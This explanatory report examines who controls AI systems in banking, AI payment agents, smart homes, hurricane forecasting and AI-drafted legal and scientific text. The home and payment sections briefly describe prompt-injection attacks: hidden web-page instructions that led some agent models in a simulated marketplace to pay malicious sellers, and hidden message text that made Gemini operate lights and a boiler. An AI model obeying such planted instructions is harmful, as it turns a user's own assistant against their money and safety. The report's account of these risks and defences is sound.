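Bank employees who can see that an account is frozen may be unable to help. If the bank has reported a suspicion of money laundering, British law generally forbids staff to tell the customer about the report if doing so could harm an investigation. The customer then has little idea what evidence would clear them, and the employee who answers the phone often has no power to lift the freeze.

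In 2022, American regulators fined Bank of America $225 million over its handling of unemployment benefits during the pandemic. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that the bank had replaced proper fraud investigations with an automated filter that froze people's accounts, and had given them little recourse when there was no fraud. The filter relied on a simple set of warning signs, so the main problem was too little human review. A more accurate model would have frozen fewer innocent people's accounts, but anyone it wrongly flagged would still have needed someone who could unfreeze their account.

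Rejected loan applicants can usually find out why they were refused, but they can't always get a person to reconsider. American lenders must usually notify applicants of a decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If they refuse the loan, they must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. If the reason is a mistake in a credit report, the applicant can dispute it, and the credit bureau generally has 30 days to investigate. But the lender need not have a person reconsider the application. EU law gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions, and the EU's highest court extended those protections to certain credit scores in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling.

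### AI agents that spend their users' money

A bank's fraud software can block a payment that the customer wants to make, whereas an AI agent can make a payment that the customer does not want. For example, an agent asked to book a flight to Paris for under £200 might choose one that lands at an airport 85 kilometres from the city.

A customer can authorise an agent by giving it a token, which replaces the card number and works only for that agent and under set conditions. Visa and Mastercard both announced such systems in April 2025. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published that September, adds a signed record of what the customer approved. A customer who is present approves the final basket and price, which puts them in the loop. If they will not be present, they sign instructions beforehand, such as a maximum price, and the agent buys when it finds a match.

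The signed record can show whether the agent exceeded its instructions, but not whether it understood them. The flight in the example costs less than £200 and goes to an airport with Paris in its name, so it meets the conditions as written. Dishonest sellers can also hide instructions in a web page to manipulate agents that read it. In a simulated marketplace that Microsoft researchers built in 2025, some models followed such instructions and sent all their payments to malicious sellers.

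A spending limit caps the loss whether or not anyone notices the mistake, as an enforced limit would have done at Knight. The limit has to apply to total spending as well as to each purchase. An agent with a limit of £50 per purchase could still spend £5,000 by making 100 purchases, while a monthly limit of £300 would stop it after six. The customer could also require the agent to ask before it buys from an unfamiliar seller, but if it asks too often, the customer may start approving requests without reading them.

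Refund rules mostly depend on whether the customer authorised the payment. A British bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day after learning of it. An American bank generally has ten business days to investigate an unauthorised debit payment, and can take up to 45 days if it provisionally returns the money. These rules should protect a customer if a thief takes over the customer's AI agent. They are less likely to help if the agent buys the wrong flight, because the customer gave it permission to pay. The customer might then have to rely on the airline's cancellation policy, or on a promise from the developer to cover the agent's mistakes.

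Trading agents are riskier because a customer cannot return shares for a refund. If an agent sells someone's pension investments during a brief crash, the exchange will usually let the trades stand unless the prices were clearly erroneous. The customer can revoke the agent's access and buy the shares back, but only at the new price.

The FCA called for tougher AI rules in July 2026, as agents began to enter consumer banking, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026). In October it announced plans for a framework covering agents' identity, the authority customers delegate to them, how they carry out transactions and who is accountable, PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports. To settle the Paris flight case, the framework would have to specify who pays when an agent follows its instructions but misunderstands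 what the customer wanted.

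## Who controls the AI systems in a home?

People usually choose the AI systems in their own homes and can unplug most of them, whereas bank customers have no say in the bank's fraud software. But few home systems work entirely inside the house. The companies that run them and the household member who holds the account can change or stop them remotely.

### What household AI does

People mostly use household AI through a voice assistant in a speaker or display. Amazon and Google have rebuilt their assistants around language models, which can handle loosely worded requests. Amazon (2026) says hundreds of millions of customers use the new Alexa. Amazon's latest small speaker connects directly to locks, lights and thermostats, and a larger one has a camera that lets the owner check on a room while away.

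Amazon's upgraded assistant, Alexa+, is free for all Prime members, according to Hively (2026), in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*. Mehrotra (2026), in *Alexa+ just quietly became way more useful*, reports that it can also pay for bookings by voice. This makes it one of the AI agents that spend their users' money. Google's equivalent, Gemini for Home, can search home camera recordings and tell a resident when the dog went out.

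These assistants still fail at simple tasks. Keverenge (2026), in *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands*, describes recurring trouble with turning off bedroom lights, setting timers and showing who is at the door. Google released more fixes in November, in an update that also let people store digital keys to their homes on their phones.

### From a spoken request to a locked door

Suppose a resident asks the assistant to lock the front door at bedtime. The speaker itself detects the wake word, such as "Alexa", then sends a recording of the request to the company's servers. Software there turns the speech into text and may check whose voice it is. A language model identifies the device and the action requested. The servers send the command to the lock through a hub in the house or the lock maker's own servers. The lock turns its bolt and sends back its status.

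Several people and companies can change the result along the way:

| Step | Resident | Another occupant | Companies | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker picks up the request | Can mute the microphone | Can give a different command | Can change what the speaker records | A voice on television can set it off |
| Servers interpret it | Can rephrase it | Can change the settings, with access to the account | Can replace the model or withdraw a feature | Can hide instructions in text the assistant reads |
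| The command travels to the device | Can do little | Can switch off the Wi-Fi | Can block or delay it | A fault at a cloud supplier can stop it |
| The device acts | Can use a key or switch, if there is one | Can reverse the action from a phone | Can disable the device's own controls | Can take over a badly secured device |

Television has set off smart speakers in people's homes. In 2017, viewers in San Diego complained that a news presenter's words had caused their Amazon speakers to try to order dollhouses.

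The resident sees only the beginning and end of this process. If the door stays unlocked, the assistant may have misunderstood the command, a server may have failed, or the lock's battery may be flat. Google keeps a history of commands that can help explain a misunderstanding, but a resident who is already in bed may not know that anything went wrong.

### A night without the cloud

Just before 3 a.m. Eastern time on 20 October 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, stopped working. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to conventional automation that maintained the internet addresses of a widely used database. One program ran slowly and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. Another program then deleted the old set as out of date, which left the database with no addresses.

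The automation could not repair the damage, so engineers had to step in. They found the cause within an hour and restored the addresses after about two and a half hours. But the backlog then overwhelmed another system, for which AWS had no established recovery procedure. The disruption lasted more than 14 hours.

An Amazon Web Services outage took smart homes offline, according to Notebookcheck's *Amazon Web Services outage broke smart beds and much more*. The best-documented failures involved heated and cooled mattress covers from Eight Sleep. A learning algorithm on cloud servers reportedly adjusts the covers' temperature (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1243*). BNN Bloomberg's *Smart bed company reveals new outage mode after AWS crash* (2025) cites a customer who wrote that a partner's side of the bed had set itself to 110°F (43°C) and would not turn down. 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked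 People’s $2,700 Smartbeds* reports that some people were stuck in a sitting position and one woman had to unplug her bed.

The buttons for changing the beds' temperature also needed an internet connection, according to *AWS outage reminds us why $2,449 Internet-dependent beds are a bad idea*. One customer woke up too hot, tapped the button repeatedly and learned only the next morning why nothing had happened.

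Eight Sleep apologised and began releasing an "outage mode" the next day. It lets users change the temperature, flatten the base or switch the bed off from a phone over Bluetooth. Since the company could add this so quickly, the beds had probably never needed the internet for these basic functions.

### When the power company sets the temperature

On a hot day in August 2022, the utility Xcel Energy locked the smart thermostats of 22,000 customers in Colorado for several hours. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* quotes Tony Talarico, who tried to turn up the air conditioning at his partner's home and found the thermostat locked at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C). Some customers reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C).

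The customers had joined a voluntary programme that paid $100 for enrolling and $25 a year. In return, Xcel could adjust their thermostats when electricity ran short. But customers had been able to override every earlier adjustment in the programme's six years, and Talarico said he had no idea that Xcel could lock him out.

Xcel had a good reason to want this control. *Electricity Demand Response* (O'Connor, 2026), written for Colorado's legislature, explains that electricity supply must always match demand, and that a utility that runs short may have to cut off whole areas in turn. If each of the 22,000 locked thermostats saved one kilowatt, together they saved 22 megawatts. One household that overrode the lock would barely affect the total, but the scheme would fail if most did.

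A blackout would have left customers with no air conditioning, so the lock may have been the better outcome for them too. Xcel's mistake was more likely failing to make customers understand what they had agreed to. It could also have let a limited number of people override the lock, starting with anyone whose health made the heat dangerous. The programme was still running in June 2026.

### Updates that residents cannot refuse

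Google will end Google Assistant, its older voice assistant, on home speakers and displays on 2 August 2027, according to *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays* (Schenck, 2026). Households can move to Gemini before then. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* warns that the change applies to everyone in the home and that they cannot switch back. One person can therefore make the decision for the whole household, and anyone who dislikes Gemini can only postpone the switch.

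In *I replaced Google Assistant with Gemini across my smart home*, Grush (2026) found that most devices carried over well, but one cheap smart plug stopped working. A JBL display stayed on the old assistant and began to misunderstand more requests. Grush also advises owners of Sonos speakers to wait, because the switch can break some of their special commands. Google's own older speakers, however, had improved dramatically after an update in late November. Companies can use remote access to repair a device or to remove something its owner relies on.

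In March 2025, Amazon removed a setting on some Echo speakers that let American owners keep their voice recordings off its servers by processing requests on the speaker. It did this shortly before releasing Alexa+, saying that its new AI features needed the cloud. Owners who had chosen a speaker for that setting could accept the change or stop using the assistant.

### Commands from strangers

In 2025 the security researchers Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair showed that instructions hidden in ordinary messages could make Google's Gemini assistant operate devices in a home. In their demonstration, Gemini switched off lights, opened shutters and turned on a boiler without the resident asking. They had told Google about the problem months before publishing. Google said it knew of no malicious use. Google also added software to detect such instructions and made the assistant ask for confirmation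 before more kinds of action.

These defences reduce the risk, but nobody has yet found a reliable way to stop language models from following instructions in the text they read. The risk therefore grows as residents connect an assistant to more messages and devices. For example, a burglar who emails instructions to an assistant can do much less if it cannot open the front door.

Attackers can also take control of a device directly. In 2024 strangers took over several Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in American homes and shouted racist abuse through the speakers. Ecovacs later promised a security update. Until the update arrived, owners could protect themselves only by switching the robots off or covering the cameras.

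### Home robots and their remote operators

1X has begun selling NEO, a two-legged robot meant for household chores. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) reports that it costs about $20,000 but that an operator in a virtual-reality headset controls it. Mielnik's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026) reported in July that customers can instead pay $499 a month and that the first robots should reach American homes in late 2026.

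Remote operators of the home robot NEO can see through its cameras and move its arms in someone's kitchen, whereas most robotaxi companies let their remote staff advise a car but not drive it. Vargas (2026) points out in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO's hands can sense touch and limit their force, but that it cannot yet do everyday chores reliably by itself, so its operators may well make it safer. For example, an operator who notices the robot gripping a wine glass too hard can loosen its fingers.

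The resident also needs some control over the operator. 1X said in 2025 that operators would connect only with the owner's approval, that owners could mark areas as off limits, and that software could blur people in the video. These protections are sensible if they work, but residents cannot easily check what an operator sees. The owner's approval also does little to protect a guest or a cleaner, who may not realise that someone is watching.

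In 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that workers hired to label images from test versions of the Roomba robot vacuum had shared some of them in private online groups, including one of a woman on a toilet. The manufacturer, iRobot, said the people in the test had agreed to send it video, but they had surely not agreed to have the images shared online.

### When one resident controls the others

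Whoever sets up a smart home usually holds the main account. In Google's system, household managers can decide whether guests and children may search the camera history. Parents have good reasons to want such settings, but an abusive partner can use the same powers to watch or frighten someone, and can keep that access after moving out.

In 2018 a British court jailed Ross Cairns for 11 months for spying on his estranged wife. He had listened to her through a wall-mounted tablet that controlled the home's heating, lights and alarm. The New York Times reported the same year that abuse victims in the United States had found their door lock codes changing every day, or heard the doorbell ring when nobody was there.

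When an abuser controls a home's AI system, the victim may not have access to the settings or know how it works. Disconnecting a device can be dangerous, since the abuser may notice and become violent. The manufacturer could cut off the abuser's access, but it would have to judge who should control the account, and an abuser could make a false request to lock a victim out. California passed a law in 2024 that lets survivors ask carmakers to end an abuser's remote access to a vehicle if they provide certain documents. The same approach would suit home locks and cameras.

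### What residents gain

A voice assistant can increase control over the home for someone who cannot reach a light switch, by letting them turn off a lamp without calling a carer. For *Accessibility Came by Accident* (2018), Pradhan, Mehta and Findlater studied 346 online reviews of Amazon's Echo that described its use by people with disabilities, and interviewed 16 blind or partially sighted users. They reported that the speaker had helped many people do things for themselves, such as operating lights or finding information. Reviews by buyers cannot show how many disabled people tried the device and gave up.

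Older people may also want a relative to be able to check a camera or turn up the heating. This can help them stay in their own homes longer, provided they agreed to it and can still switch the camera off.

### Which remedies work?

The simplest remedy is a physical control that works without the internet, such as an ordinary key for a door lock. Eight Sleep's buttons did not work without it. Someone who relies on voice control because they cannot turn a key needs a second way to operate the lock that they can use.

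Local processing means that devices in the house carry out commands themselves. The new Echo Dot has a chip for running AI on the device, but Amazon says it improves how the speaker detects conversation and filters out noise. Home Assistant, a free program that people can run on a small computer at home, can already control many devices without outside servers. It takes some skill to set up, so the household may come to depend on the one person who understands it. A manufacturer could make local control easier by having the speaker itself handle a few essential commands, such as those for lights, locks and heating, and using the cloud for everything else.

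Confirmation works best for actions that are risky and rare, since people stop paying attention to frequent requests. Requiring a user's confirmation before the assistant unlocks a door or turns on a heater would stop many hidden instructions. But it would not stop an abusive account holder, who can approve their own commands.

Rules on support periods address what happens when a manufacturer stops supporting a product. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission examined 184 connected products in 2024 and found that, for nearly 89% of them, the manufacturer did not state on the product's web page how long it would provide software updates. According to eWeek's *Google Retires Nest Mini and Nest Audio*, Google stopped making those two speakers in 2026 and still updates them, but has not said when it will stop.

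Since April 2024, British law has required manufacturers to state how long they will provide security updates, but it sets no minimum. From December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will generally require at least five years of security updates. Five years is short for a lock or a boiler control, and a company can still remove features while providing security updates.

Owners would also benefit from a rule requiring devices to keep their basic functions after support ends. When Google stopped supporting its oldest Nest thermostats in October 2025, owners could no longer control them through the app but could still set the temperature by turning the dial.

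## What do human forecasters still decide when AI predicts the weather?

An AI weather model only produces a forecast. Meteorologists use it to write the official forecast, and public officials then decide whether to tell people to evacuate, so several people can correct a mistake before it does any harm. But the best AI model now predicts hurricane paths more accurately than the experts who can overrule it, so they also have to know when not to change its forecast.

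### How an AI weather model works

In a conventional weather model, a supercomputer solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move. An AI model instead learns how the atmosphere tends to change by training on decades of analyses, which are estimates of the global weather at particular moments in the past.

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes the Google DeepMind model that American hurricane forecasters use. The model divides the world into a grid with points about 28 km apart and predicts 84 quantities at each point, such as temperature and wind at 13 heights. It uses the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier to predict the state six hours ahead. It then treats that prediction as the current state and repeats. Sixty steps make a 15-day forecast, which takes less than a minute on one of Google's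 AI chips, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026).

Small random variations at each step let the model produce 1,000 different forecasts from the same starting point. If 300 of them predict hurricane-force winds in a town, the estimated chance is 30%.

AI forecasts still start from an estimate of current weather, called an analysis, that comes from a physics-based system. To produce it, weather agencies combine measurements from satellites, aircraft, balloons and ground stations with a recent physics-based forecast, which fills in the places nobody measured. The South Florida Sun Sentinel (2026) quotes hurricane specialist Bryan Norcross as saying that most AI models, including DeepMind's, use the analysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

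ECMWF added its own AI model, AIFS, to its regular service in February 2025. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) started using AI models that June, and its parent agency, NOAA, introduced an AI version of its global forecasting system in December. In 2026 the NHC added DeepMind's model to some of the combined forecasts that its staff consult, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

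### How the model compares with the official forecast

In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, the five-day forecasts of DeepMind's AI model missed a storm's position by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's physics-based system. The physics-based system was as accurate as the AI model's five-day forecasts only up to about 3.75 days ahead, so the AI model gives forecasters roughly 30 hours more warning. Its three-day wind speed forecasts were also about 7 km/h more accurate than those of a specialised American hurricane model.

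The NHC compared the model with its own forecasters after the 2025 season. In the Atlantic, the model's track forecasts were slightly better than the official ones from 12 to 72 hours ahead, and its intensity forecasts were about as good as the official ones, according to the Insurance Institute's *The hurricane AI saw coming* (2026). In the eastern Pacific, its track forecasts were better than the official ones from two to five days ahead, according to The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025’s huge hurricanes*.

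Up to 6 September 2026, DeepMind's track forecasts were as much as 30% more accurate than the NHC's at five days, while the two sets of intensity forecasts were about equally accurate. These figures come from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, and appear in WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Franklin co-authored DeepMind's paper, but anyone with the forecasts can check them against the storms' actual positions. A bigger limitation is that the Atlantic had only one hurricane all season, according to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026), so the 2026 results depend mostly on the Pacific. They are also preliminary, because the NHC normally publishes its official verification the following year.

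The one Atlantic hurricane, Isaias, struck near Destin, Florida, on 9 October. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models first pointed towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's pointed to the Florida Panhandle from the start. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that the main physics-based systems also predicted landfall at least a day later than it happened. A town that relied on them could still have been evacuating when the storm arrived. DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall three days ahead, to within a few hours.

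### What forecasters still decide

Forecasters first have to decide which models best fit a storm and how to combine them. Dan Brown, operations chief at the National Hurricane Center, told AFP that a single model's prediction of a storm's path or strength can "wildly flip" from one run to the next.

When AI and physics-based models disagree, human forecasters still have to decide how seriously to take each forecast, and the AI model is not always the right choice. On 17 February 2026, ECMWF's AI model correctly predicted heavy snow in New York five days later, while its physics-based model showed no storm (Sutherland, 2026, *How AI Beat the Old Guard*). In mid-September, DeepMind's forecasts suggested that a disturbance in the Atlantic could become the season's first hurricane, but physics-based models gave it a lower chance (Lowry, 2026, *New Area to Watch Over the Middle Atlantic this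 Week*). The first hurricane did not form until 7 October, though that alone does not make DeepMind's forecasts wrong, because they only suggested that a hurricane might form.

Forecasters can also use only the parts of a model's forecast that are reliable. In 2025, ECMWF's AI model predicted hurricane tracks well, but its intensity forecasts were worse than simple historical averages. In August 2026, ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the intensity error by two-thirds in tests on the previous season. So far, the correction applies only to the model's single forecast, not to the sets of many forecasts that hurricane specialists prefer.

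Some information reaches the forecaster before it reaches the model. DeepMind's forecasts arrive about six and a half hours after the time of the analysis they start from. If an aircraft flies into a storm in the meantime and finds it has strengthened, the forecaster can raise the predicted wind speed immediately.

Local effects need separate work because a whole bay can fit between two points on a 28 km grid. Storm surge, the seawater that wind pushes ashore, depends heavily on the shape of the coast and seabed. Alet and colleagues still want their model to predict surge and precise wind gusts, among other things.

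Forecasters issue warnings and advise the state and local officials who order evacuations. These officials weigh the chance of a disaster against the cost of preparing for it. Suppose an evacuation costs $5 million and would prevent $100 million of harm if a hurricane hits. The evacuation is worthwhile on average if the chance of a hit is above 5%. More generally, a precaution that costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* is worthwhile on average if the probability of the disaster is above *C*/*L*.

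The AI model can estimate the probability, but people have to decide which financial costs and other harms to count. For example, evacuating a hospital can kill some patients, and a false alarm may make residents less willing to leave next time.

### When do forecasters improve on the model?

A person and an AI together should do better than the AI alone. On average, though, the National Hurricane Center's recent track forecasts were no more accurate than DeepMind's, even though its staff could consult DeepMind's forecasts.

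The forecasters may have given too much weight to less accurate models. Suppose a forecaster combines two models whose errors are unrelated, and one model's errors are typically twice as large as the other's. A simple average of the two has a typical error 12% larger than that of the better model alone. If the forecaster instead gives the better model 80% of the weight, the typical error is 11% smaller than that of the better model alone. Giving the less accurate models too much weight would have been an easy mistake in 2025, when DeepMind's new model had little operational record.

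Alet and colleagues found that DeepMind's model should often get much more than an equal share of the weight when combined with other models. Adding it, suitably weighted, to a combination of existing models similar to one the NHC uses improved track forecasts by 28% on average and intensity forecasts by 6%. For intensity more than a few days ahead, the existing combination was better than DeepMind's model alone, so forecasters still have good reason to consult the older models.

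Forecasters also give up some accuracy on purpose to keep the forecast steady. When a model's track suddenly shifts, they usually move the official forecast only part of the way until later runs confirm the change. Otherwise, a county might order an evacuation, cancel it the next day and then order it again. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to the Hawaiian island of Kauaʻi in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts had the smallest track errors overall but jumped back and forth before settling on a shift to the east. The NHC moved its forecast east gradually, and Franklin thought it had settled on the right track sooner.

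To find out which of its forecasters' changes help, the National Hurricane Center (NHC) could record what the best model predicted, how the forecaster changed the prediction and why, and whether the change brought it closer to what happened. It might find, for example, that changes based on aircraft data help but changes towards an older model don't. The NHC could also test whether steadier forecasts lead officials to make better decisions, which average track errors don't measure.

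### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Physics-based models can apply the same equations to weather that has never happened, but an AI model has to generalise from the examples it was trained on. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model called FourCastNet could do this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained versions of the model on weather from 1979 to 2015, and for one version they removed all the data containing tropical cyclones of roughly Category 3 to 5, the strongest on the five-step scale of wind speed. They tested the versions on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

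The version trained on all the data predicted the storms' development fairly well but somewhat underestimated their strength. The version trained without strong storms failed. When Hurricane Lee was about to strengthen rapidly in 2023, all of that version's forecasts showed the storm weakening at first, and it later predicted roughly a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5. Nothing in the output indicated a problem. Another version, trained without a random quarter of the data, did about as well as the full one, so the failure was not caused by having less data.

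When the researchers removed strong storms in only one ocean from the training data, the model could still partly predict them there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. This may also explain how AI models predicted the extreme rain in Dubai in April 2024. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) found that rainfall around the city reached 60 mm in 12 hours, while the maximum there in the training data was 33 mm. Two of the three models they examined still predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. The training data contained similar storms with as much rain in other parts of the world, and the researchers found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker ones.

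Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested three AI models on heat, cold and wind that broke local records in 2020. ECMWF's physics-based model forecast these records better than the AI models at almost every forecast length, although most of the AI models were better on ordinary weather. The further the weather exceeded the old record, the more the AI models underestimated it.

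DeepMind's newer model addresses some of these concerns. Its developers trained it on global weather and on records of nearly 5,000 tropical cyclones so that it could learn how strong storms really get. In 2025 it helped the NHC predict that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and hit Jamaica. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related DeepMind model on storms from 2025. It gave better track forecasts than ECMWF's physics-based system for about 90% of the 41 storms they compared, but the winds on its global grid were still too weak.

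Melissa was exceptionally strong, but the training data included earlier Category 5 storms, so the model's success does not show how it would handle a storm stronger than any on record. If the AI predicted a weaker storm than the physics-based models did, forecasters would have good reason to take the physics-based models seriously, even though the AI is usually more accurate.

### Why is control easier here than in medicine?

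Five days after making a five-day forecast, the NHC can measure its error in kilometres, so forecasters get the regular feedback that most experiments on people and AI left out. A forecast does not change the storm, but a sepsis alert can change what doctors do and record, which is partly why a hospital cannot check its alert so easily.

This feedback is much less useful for rare events. In the 2025 experiment, the version of FourCastNet trained without strong storms scored about as well on everyday global weather as the version trained with them. An agency that looked only at those scores would have missed the model's inability to predict a Category 5 hurricane.

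Forecasters can also compare several models, while a doctor often sees the answer of only one AI system. Comparing models helps most when they make different mistakes. If two equally accurate models have unrelated errors, averaging them cuts the typical error by 29%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, so that they nearly always go wrong together, averaging cuts it by less than 3%. The errors of physics-based models are often more closely related to one another than to the errors in DeepMind's forecasts. But Zhang and colleagues found that AI models tended to go wrong on the same record-breaking events, so agreement among five AI models may be weaker evidence than it seems.

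The AI's forecast is also only advice, and forecasters usually have hours or days to consider it. But they do not control who else uses it. Google publishes its cyclone forecasts online and tells readers to rely on their national weather agency for warnings. If Google's forecast and the agency's disagree, some people may follow Google's.

### What could weaken forecasters' control?

A government might retire its physics-based models to save money, since AI models are far cheaper to run and usually more accurate. Forecasters would then lose the independent check most likely to help with unprecedented weather. Today's AI models also start from an estimate of current atmospheric conditions, called the analysis, and physics-based models help produce it. Developers are working on AI that could produce the analysis instead, but an agency would need to test it through many extreme events before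 relying on it alone.

Staff cuts could do harm sooner. The US National Weather Service lost more than 550 employees in the first half of 2025, and some offices launched fewer weather balloons. Fewer balloons mean fewer measurements in the analysis, which can worsen both AI and physics-based forecasts. The service later received permission to hire about 450 people. Agencies also need people who understand the new models. Wallace Hogsett, who led the National Hurricane Center's work on bringing AI into its forecasts, has left and launched a weather technology company in June 2026.

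The remaining forecasters could lose some skill if they usually accept the AI's predicted track, as may have happened to doctors who used AI for colonoscopies. They could practise by writing some forecasts before looking at the AI's, and would learn within days how accurate their own were.

Weather agencies also depend on the companies that build the models. Google released the code and trained models for its cyclone system in August 2026, so an agency could keep running them if Google ended its service. The agency would still need its own engineers to maintain the models and a new analysis of the atmosphere every few hours.

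## Does the person who signs AI-written text control what it says?

Someone who signs an AI-written letter, court brief or report may never learn that it was wrong unless a reader checks it, whereas a weather forecaster who changes an AI forecast finds out within days whether the change helped.

A person can control a text by deciding what it says, by checking that it is true and by answering for it afterwards. Suppose a council officer has to reply to a tenant's complaint about damp. The officer could read the inspection report, decide that the council should pay for repairs, ask an AI system to put this into a polite letter, and compare the draft with the report before signing. That officer has all three kinds of control. But the officer could also paste in the complaint, ask for a reply and sign whatever comes back. The officer would then have left the content to the AI system and checked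 nothing, but would still have to answer for the letter, and the tenant could not tell from the signature how it was written.

### How much text does AI write?

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) estimated in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* that 89% of open-access biomedical papers showed such signs by December 2025. They counted words that language models use unusually often. That month, half of all abstracts contained the word "these", compared with the 33% expected from the trend before ChatGPT. If AI had helped with a share *b* of the abstracts and put "these" into every one, then 0.33(1 − *b*) + *b* = 0.50, which makes *b* about 25%. Some AI-assisted abstracts don't contain the word, so the true share must be higher. The researchers therefore searched for any of a large set of such words, so that nearly every AI-assisted paper would contain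 at least one.

This method assumes that people's own vocabulary has followed its old trend, although some people may have picked up words from AI and others now avoid them. The 89% also includes papers in which AI may have polished only a paragraph. Over the whole of 2025, the share was 37% in mainly English-speaking countries and 72% elsewhere, so many authors probably used AI to improve their English. A researcher who has AI correct the grammar of a finished draft has still decided what the paper says.

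Other estimates rely on detectors, programs that recognise patterns typical of AI writing. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran two detectors on a sample of 5.1 million web pages. They used pages from before 2022 to measure how often the detectors wrongly flagged human writing, and texts of known origin to measure how often the detectors missed AI writing. After correcting for both errors, they estimated that 24% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was lower on American government and university sites than on commercial ones.

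Detectors are less dependable on legal writing, which is full of stock phrases. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same court complaints, depending on its settings. After recalibrating their detectors using filings that cited AI-invented cases, the Stanford researchers found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined from Santa Clara County, California.

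Liang and colleagues estimated that by late 2024 AI had written or substantially changed up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases and about 14% in United Nations press releases. The shares have probably grown since. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) cites informal analyses that found signs of AI in executives' prepared remarks to investors and in federal court opinions, but few in companies' SEC filings.

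Readers usually can't tell which texts involved AI. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) examined 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025 and found AI-written text in about 9% of them. The researchers read 200 of those flagged articles, and only seven disclosed the use of AI.

### Citations that nobody looked up

None of these estimates shows whether a person checked the text. An invented citation is better evidence that nobody did, because looking up a case or an article takes only a minute or two. Language models invent citations because they produce plausible text, and a made-up case can look as plausible as a real one. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that AI had invented 146,932 of the references in papers from 2025. Journals and preprint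 sites caught only a fraction of the errors.

Courts have dealt with the same problem since at least 2023. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court asked for the decisions, they submitted text that ChatGPT had also written. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of such incidents, generally includes one only if a court has found or implied that someone relied on invented material. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

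New cases in the database fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third, which Charlotin attributes largely to better AI tools. The database may also miss more of the remaining errors. A court can quickly establish that a cited case does not exist, but someone has to read a real case to discover that a lawyer has misdescribed it.

This kind of error occurred in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery. On 22 January 2026 the plaintiffs filed a brief signed by Richard Rollo, who chaired the AI subcommittee at the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger. Rollo had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft and condense the arguments. Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that Rollo left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and filed the brief without checking them himself.

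Five days later, the other side told the court that the brief contained invented quotations and legal principles. Rollo filed a correction the next day. The judge, Lori Will, wrote in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026) that the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. For example, the brief still cited a real 2002 decision for a principle about the financial interests of people who run companies, but that decision was about spending company money for personal benefit and did not contain the principle.

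Under the court's rules, a lawyer's signature certifies that the legal arguments rest on existing law, to the best of the lawyer's knowledge after a reasonable inquiry. Will wrote that a lawyer cannot meet this duty by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program". In November she ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 but spared the firm, which required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. She saw no point in sending him on an AI ethics course because he had already taken several and led training at the firm. He knew what he was supposed to check, so more training would probably not have prevented the error.

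Other signers have too little time to check the text. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a local lawyer in another Delaware case who received a brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its invented authorities. The magistrate judge found that all three lawyers had broken professional rules, but fined only the other two.

### Judges, prosecutors and consultants

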